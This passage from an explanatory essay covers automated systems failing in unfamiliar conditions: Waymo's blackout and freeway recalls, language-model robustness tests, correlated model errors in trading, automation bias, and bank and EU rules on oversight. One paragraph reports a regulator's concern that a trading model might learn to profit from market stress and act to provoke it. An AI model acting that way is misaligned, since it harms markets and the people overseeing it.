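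A real queue could be worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. A worker who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car that still can't move because the one in front is waiting too. Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays spiral.

### What Waymo changed

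Waymo's main changes reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. At the hearing, Waymo said it had set up a way to prioritise urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training.

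Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. The rule had worked in smaller outages but stopped working partly because Waymo had put many more cars on the road. Without the confirmations, the cars will make some mistakes that a remote worker might have caught.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. The cars recognised the dark signals, but they had not encountered an outage this large with a fleet this size. The new software should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake could produce many different requests at once and also cut the phone network. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials, which would test the remote workers and the hotline as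 well as the cars.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026 several of its cars entered freeway construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some cars had driven past signs saying a ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

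On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department said the incursions had continued despite earlier restrictions and fixes, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere and said the incidents had involved no injuries or crashes.

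Later that month Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars, some of which had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

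Roadworks are common, but crews arrange cones, signs and trucks differently each time. Roadworks also change what a driver should do on an otherwise familiar road. The news reports don't explain what Waymo changed over the summer, so it is unclear whether the fix was too narrow or the November closures exposed a different fault. Keeping the cars off freeways is a hard limit that works in either case.

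### How a good average can hide rare failures

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the total distance, that is roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020. The human figure includes an estimate of crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

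Independent research supports this. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which judged which of Waymo's crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, the cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was less driving data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

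Rare conditions barely affect such an average, as with the car camera's night pictures. Suppose 0.01% of the 271.3 million miles, or about 27,000 miles, were driven in conditions as unusual as a city-wide blackout. At 100 injury crashes per million miles, more than 25 times the average human rate, the cars would have had about three crashes in those conditions. Removing those three would lower the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.66.

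No crashes in those 27,000 miles would not be very reassuring either. By the rule of three from the first section, that record would be compatible with a rate as high as 110 crashes per million miles, about 29 times the human average.

The crash figures also leave out other kinds of harm, such as a car blocking an ambulance or driving between construction workers without hitting anyone. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the roads where regulators stepped in. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from earlier miles may not reflect how its cars drive now.

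These problems do not cancel the cars' benefit on ordinary days. If the comparison is right, the cars avoided about 840 injury crashes, far more harm than anyone has documented from the blackout. But those crashes would have been spread over several years and five metropolitan areas, whereas hundreds of stopped cars can get in the way during a single emergency. A city has reason to want both a low average crash rate and a plan for emergencies like the blackout.

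### Broadly trained models on altered tasks

Some developers hope to reduce rare failures by using models trained on much more than their own data. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. The simulator can create situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. Researchers can more easily study whether broad training makes models less brittle by looking at language models, which people use for many tasks that the developers did not choose in advance.

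One way to test general-purpose models is to change a familiar question so that a memorised answer no longer works. In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which became the right choice. The score of Llama 3.3, a standard language model, fell by about 38 percentage points. The scores of two models trained to reason step by step fell less, by about 9 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini. The sample was small. People may also find it harder to reject every option than to recognise a correct one, so reliance on memory may not explain the whole drop.

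Kaixuan Huang and colleagues separated these explanations better in a 2025 test called MATH-Perturb. They wrote two altered versions of 279 difficult mathematics problems, one that the original method could still solve and one in which a small change in wording required a different method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the second version than on the first. Some models identified the type of problem and applied the usual method even though it no longer worked, much as MYCIN did with cholera. But the second version was also harder, which accounts for part of the drop.

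Another 2025 study, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, used puzzles of adjustable size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11, so the number of moves was a poor guide to what the model could do. The researchers suggested that the larger river puzzles are rare on the web. Critics pointed out that some of the biggest river puzzles in the study had no solution and that some of the longest answers exceeded the models' output limits, but neither objection applies to the 11-move puzzle.

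All these models are much weaker than the ones available in late 2026, and scores on unfamiliar tasks have risen quickly. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in March 2025, requires the solver to work out a new rule for each puzzle from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 solved about 3% of them that spring, while the average person solved about 60%. In February 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 84.6%.

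This is strong evidence that models can learn to handle rules they have not seen, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task, because the puzzles share a format. The organisation that runs the test noticed that an earlier Gemini 3 model used the test's usual colour code in its reasoning without being told it, which suggests that its training data included similar puzzles.

### Forecasting events that have not happened

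Forecasting contests avoid that problem because the answers don't exist when the model makes its prediction. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines on the forecasting website Metaculus. In October, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that no AI had won the contest before.

Metaculus also compares teams of people and bots directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) covers questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

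These results suggest that models trained on old text can do more than repeat it. The bots had to combine general knowledge with recent information to estimate the chances of events that had not occurred. Human experts also rely on the past, so matching them on new questions is a reasonable test of how well a system handles ordinary change.

The contests are less informative about shocks. Someone has to think of an event before writing a question about it, so the questions leave out events nobody imagined. Many questions are also about new cases of a familiar kind, such as whether a government will pass a law by a certain date. A forecaster can do well on those by starting from how often similar events have happened. If a season contains no event like the closure of 2001 or the negative oil price of 2020, its scores don't show which team would have handled one better.

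### Trading agents that may act alike

When many firms rely on the same model, an error in it can affect all of them at once. If 100 trading firms follow one model that has a 5% chance of wrongly selling on a given day, there is a 5% chance that all 100 wrongly sell that day. As with the mortgage defaults, 100 independent mistakes would almost never happen on the same day.

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A firm that buys a second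 model as a check may therefore get less protection than it expects.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira had language models trade a simulated stock under instructions to act as value investors, followers of price trends or market makers. The models followed their instructions even when this lost money, and the simulated market produced bubbles and slow reactions to news like those in real markets. Lopez-Lira warned that agents built on similar models may respond to the same information in the same way, which could destabilise prices. Because the traders were simulated, the experiment shows a possible mechanism but not how often it occurs in real markets.

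Other experiments found less imitation. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave language models a trading game that earlier researchers had used with people. The models relied more on their own information than the human players had, and were less likely to follow the crowd. When explicitly instructed to maximise profit, they could be led to follow others when that was profitable. But models that ignore the crowd can still trade alike if they interpret the same news in the same way.

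In a late 2025 contest, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures. After about two and a half weeks, the best had gained about 22% and the worst had lost more than 60%. One short contest with borrowed money is weak evidence of skill, but it shows that models with the same instructions and market data can trade very differently.

In *Monsters in the deep*, a speech by an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) considers what would happen if neural-network traders became common. Hall expects successful models to attract money from human traders, leaving fewer people with different views. As more money follows the same strategy, firms borrow more to maintain their profits, as quantitative funds did before August 2007. The market then works well in calm periods but is less able to absorb a shock.

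Hall called this view an intuition and accepted that a population of neural networks might be as varied as the traders it replaced. He was describing a possible future, not something he had seen in the market. He suggested precautions including internal loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch. He thought it less dangerous to use neural networks only to find trading ideas and to use simpler, more predictable programs to carry them out, which he understood to be current practice.

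In April 2025 the committee warned that widespread use of a few models could lead firms to take similar positions. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. In that second case the model would be exploiting a pattern in its data, so the concern does not depend on unfamiliar conditions.

### Whether broad training removes the edge or hides it

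Those who favour broad training can point out that many situations are unfamiliar only to a narrow system. MYCIN failed on the cholera case because its rules did not include the fact that dehydration kills, which appears many times in any large collection of medical text. A navigation app with general knowledge could recognise that a street might be empty because of an evacuation order. Lenat wanted Cyc to have this kind of general knowledge, but people had to enter its facts by hand, whereas a model learns them from text. The models' rapid gains on ARC-AGI-2 and in the forecasting contests suggest that they can also apply what they know to new cases.

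When a system fails less often, its remaining failures can be harder to find. Suppose broad training reduces the share of cases a system can't handle from 1% to 0.1%. The detector in the previous section's example would still catch 95% of such cases, but the share of its alarms that are correct would fall from 16% to 2%. In every 100,000 cases, the detector would miss five that the system can't handle instead of 50, so the system would be safer. But staff may stop checking the alarms because so few are correct, and then all 100 cases that the system can't handle would get through.

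People also judge the limits of a model's abilities from what they have seen it do. Someone who can solve a 31-move puzzle can probably learn an 11-move one, and people may expect the same of a model. In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied such expectations using almost 19,000 judgements about 79 kinds of task. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted those models in areas where they were still unreliable.

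The evidence favours broad training for reducing failures, especially where the missing knowledge has been written down. It gives much less reason to relax the limits on what a system can do, because users have fewer chances to learn where a system fails when it fails less often. Tests can make up for that only if their cases come from the conditions in which people will use the system, and no such cases exist yet for a new kind of blackout or market crash.

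## Human override, model review and the law

When designers cannot test a system for a new kind of emergency, they often rely on a person to take over. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to make this plan less likely to work. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the rarest and hardest ones. Automation also removes the routine work from which operators would have learned to handle those tasks.

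### How automation wears away skill

An experienced plant operator changes the output with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching automatic controls may react like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant is harder to run than usual. In an emergency, there is no time to get a feel for what the process is doing first. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this.

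Watching for faults is difficult too. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Automatic controls may also compensate for a growing fault, which hides it until it is too large to control.

Bainbridge offered more reasoning than data, and later evidence supports much but not all of her argument. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble recognising a failed instrument or keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid,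 and in 22% of those done without the aid afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the aid, but other changes over the same months could also explain the drop.

In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilots had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two copilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

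### Why people follow wrong advice

Even a skilled person may fail to step in because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had an aid that was usually right, and all had gauges that they knew were always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

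Professionals also follow wrong advice from automated systems. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

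In 2000, Skitka's group tested whether warning people about automation bias or adding a second person would reduce it. Training made people less likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid, but no more likely to notice events that the aid had missed. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

### When overriding a forecast helps

Sales forecasts are useful for studying overrides because companies make thousands of them and soon learn how accurate they were. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Three made medicines, food and cleaning products, and the fourth was a retailer. At each company, software produced the forecasts and staff could then change them.

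The total number of forecasts in the study overstates the evidence on overrides. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that staff changed 61% to 92% of forecasts at the three manufacturers, but only 8% to 14% at the retailer, which supplied most of the data. In total, staff changed about 12,500 forecasts.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007) reported in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that staff changes to the software's forecasts reduced the average percentage error at the manufacturers by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones made little difference and often did harm. Changes that lowered a forecast were much more likely to help than changes that raised it, and more than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. For example, if the software forecasts sales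 of 600 units, staff raise this to 650, and the company sells 580, the error grows from 20 units to 70.

Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did better because managers would notice if one went wrong, so staff mostly risked them when they had reliable information about a coming event. Many small changes were attempts to explain random movements or to show that the forecaster was doing something. Telling staff to make bigger changes would therefore be a mistake, since the size was probably a sign of good information rather than the cause of the improvement. The increases did badly because staff were too optimistic about promotions and price cuts. If the manufacturers had allowed only reductions, the gain would have been over 20 points.

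At the retailer, staff's increases to the forecasts raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is deliberately higher than the most likely sales. They called both the stock estimate and the sales estimate "forecasts", so another manager could easily have mistaken one for the other.

Later research is mixed. In 2013 Andrey Davydenko and Robert Fildes showed that whether such changes help can depend on how researchers measure error. The changes they studied improved accuracy on average by the measure they recommended but reduced it by some traditional ones. In 2018 Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues published a study of 15 companies that used a test to rank job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the ranking got workers who left sooner.

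The most relevant case for silent failures comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff could check the score against the details of the call and the family's records.

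Overrides seem to help when a person has specific information that the system lacks. How much they help also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions, corrects 40% of the system's mistakes and wrongly reverses 1% of its correct answers. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer removes 40 mistakes and adds 99. If a shock raises the error rate to 30%, the same reviewer removes 1,200 mistakes and adds 70. A company that measures the value of human review in ordinary months could reasonably decide to end it, and then lack reviewers when it needs them. The calculation assumes that the reviewer performs as well in the shock as before, which Bainbridge gives good reason to doubt.

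### What an override needs

Before overriding a system, a person needs a signal that something is wrong. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, and wanted displays to show what each reading should be. A signal works best if it comes from outside the system under review. Staff in Allegheny County had the caller's account, but a reviewer who sees only a score and a stated confidence has little reason to object.

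Operators also need time to act. If a plant can run for several minutes while the operator works out what has happened, a manual shutdown is practical. For faults that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Trading halts and kill switches with preset limits are based on the same reasoning.

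Authority matters because stopping a system causes an immediate, visible loss, while the accident it prevents remains hypothetical. An operator who has to persuade a sales manager first will probably intervene late. Bainbridge's paper describes the opposite problem at one automated plant, where managers had to be present at night to stop the staff switching to manual control.

Practice is the hardest condition to meet. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or train on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

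Finally, an override needs enough staff to handle a surge in cases. If a shock raises the number of flagged payments at a bank from 1,000 a day to 10,000, employees who had three minutes for each payment now have 18 seconds. They can let a queue build up, as happened with Waymo's confirmation requests, or approve nearly every payment.

### How banks review their models

Override applies to one decision at a time, whereas model review determines whether a bank should rely on a model at all. After the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out a full system for model review in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. A sound model could therefore still be risky if a bank used it in conditions it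 was not designed for.

Review began during development, when developers had to state the model's purpose, document its limits and justify their data. They also had to test the model under conditions they would not ordinarily expect and feed it extreme values to find where it stopped working. Such a test might have caught the flaw in the software that rejected negative oil prices in 2020.

The second element was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who could get the model changed. The regulators thought this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers generally should not have built or used the model, and bonuses should not reward them for approving it. The regulators warned against relying on the model's users for this criticism, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a trader who must keep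 VaR under a limit has little reason to report that the model underestimates it.

The bank then had to monitor the model in use and review it at least once a year. The regulators thought monitoring was especially important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. Their example was a credit model that does not account for changes in how a bank selects borrowers, which is close to what happened with mortgages before 2007. Banks also had to track overrides. If staff often overrode a model, or if their overrides consistently improved its results, the model probably needed revision.

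The last element was outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. For a 99% one-day VaR, losses should exceed the forecast on 2.5 days in 250 on average. International bank rules have treated five or more such days as a warning. With a correct model, there would be five or more by chance about 11% of the time. If losses exceeded the forecast twice as often as they should, there would still be fewer than five such days about 44% of the time. A year of back-testing is therefore a weak check even in ordinary conditions. The guidance also recommended checking whether the bad days came in clusters, since five in one week are more worrying than five spread over a year.

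### The guidance that replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced these rules with a shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It keeps the main ideas of sound development, effective challenge, monitoring and outcomes analysis, but is less specific about how banks should apply them. The table draws on both texts and on a law firm's comparison, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

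| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Meaning of "model" | A quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |
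| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Tests with extreme inputs | Expected | No mention |
| Analysis of overrides | Expected | No mention |

The new guidance may still apply to smaller banks if they rely heavily on complex models. But no bank will face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that its practices are unsafe.

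The removal of the passage on extreme inputs may matter most for failures in unfamiliar conditions. The new guidance suggests testing models on data from other samples and periods, which is useful only if those data contain something unusual. Large banks still face separate stress tests of their capital, but those do not examine every model. The guidance still keeps the advice to consider how several models could fail together because they share data or assumptions.

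### What the exclusions leave uncovered

The 2026 guidance also excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software", but only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use. A portfolio insurance rule would probably count as a model, because it rests on a theory of option prices. An order router like Knight Capital's or a filter that discards prices below zero probably would not. Knight and Interactive Brokers were brokers, so bank guidance did not apply to them, but banks run similar software.

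A bank could therefore thoroughly review a model that estimates the risk of fraud but give less attention to the rule that freezes an account when the estimate passes 90%. The agencies expect banks to control excluded tools through their general risk management. The guidance contains no method for reviewing these tools, so whether that works depends on each bank.

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects to removing them without a replacement. Under the old approach, each model had an owner and a reviewer. When one agent's output becomes another's input, a mistake can pass through several agents before it reaches anyone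 responsible for the result.

On 4 November the OCC filled part of this gap with a framework for its bank examiners. It covers what the US government now calls "super intelligence", a term that includes ordinary AI. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by the possible consequences of failure instead of its technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This test sorts risks better than the April guidance's definition of "model", because it covers rule-based systems as well as those that produce estimates.

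The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence distinguishes two kinds of human control. A "human in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the second requires both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Examiners may also look at fallback arrangements and at rare events that could cause serious harm, but the framework creates no requirements for banks.

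*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own questions and risk levels for AI examinations in September. Examiners are not required to use them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, including many that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. Providers must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

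The results of training in the 2000 experiment suggest that awareness alone may achieve little. For systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks might work better than those in the experiment, where the crews worked together.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover most of what people need to override a system, but they set no response time or minimum number of staff, so an operator could comply on an ordinary day and still have far too few people in an emergency.

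Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. A system must be as resilient as possible to faults and errors within it or in its surroundings, which backup plans can help achieve. Systems that continue to learn after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This can happen when an airline's forecasts lead to the bookings they predict, and those bookings are used in later forecasts. Words such as "appropriate" and "as possible" leave much of the detail to technical standards. The article does not require a system to work in every situation.

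The Act treats written rules much as the US guidance does. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, but includes programs that draw conclusions from encoded expert knowledge. In 2025 the European Commission gave early medical expert systems as an example, so a program like MYCIN would count as AI. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include banks' market risk models or trading programs, and driverless cars come under separate vehicle laws.

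These requirements are still untested in practice. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

### Whether reviewers check the paperwork or the risk

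Critics of model review argue that it can produce a well-documented model without showing how the model, or the people using it, would behave in a crisis. The American Banker article points out that Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had a risk committee. It argues that committees and policies can make things worse by giving the impression that somebody has dealt with a risk.

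A more recent example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew about $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time. The bank had also repeatedly broken its internal limits on interest-rate risk. In 2022 its managers dealt with one breach by changing the model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk.

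US supervisors partly agree with the critics. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus more on problems that seriously threaten a bank's safety and less on shortcomings in procedure or documentation, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). In February 2026 it began reviewing its outstanding findings and will downgrade or close those that do not meet this standard, according to its *Supervisory Developments*.

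Others think the change goes too far. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald described the change as part of the biggest overhaul of bank supervision since 2008 and said critics feared it would weaken the financial system. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop the new limits on examiners' criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

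The supervisors are right that a long list of findings did not save Silicon Valley Bank. But a model that will fail in unfamiliar conditions usually poses no visible threat beforehand. In calm years, the main evidence of its weaknesses may be a document that lists its assumptions or a test with extreme inputs. An examiner who gives less weight to documents therefore needs another way to find them. One option is a drill in which bank staff work for a day without an important model, much as the continuity rules of 2003 called for firms to use or test their backup sites. A drill would show whether staff have the time, authority and practice to manage without the model, although they would know it was a drill.
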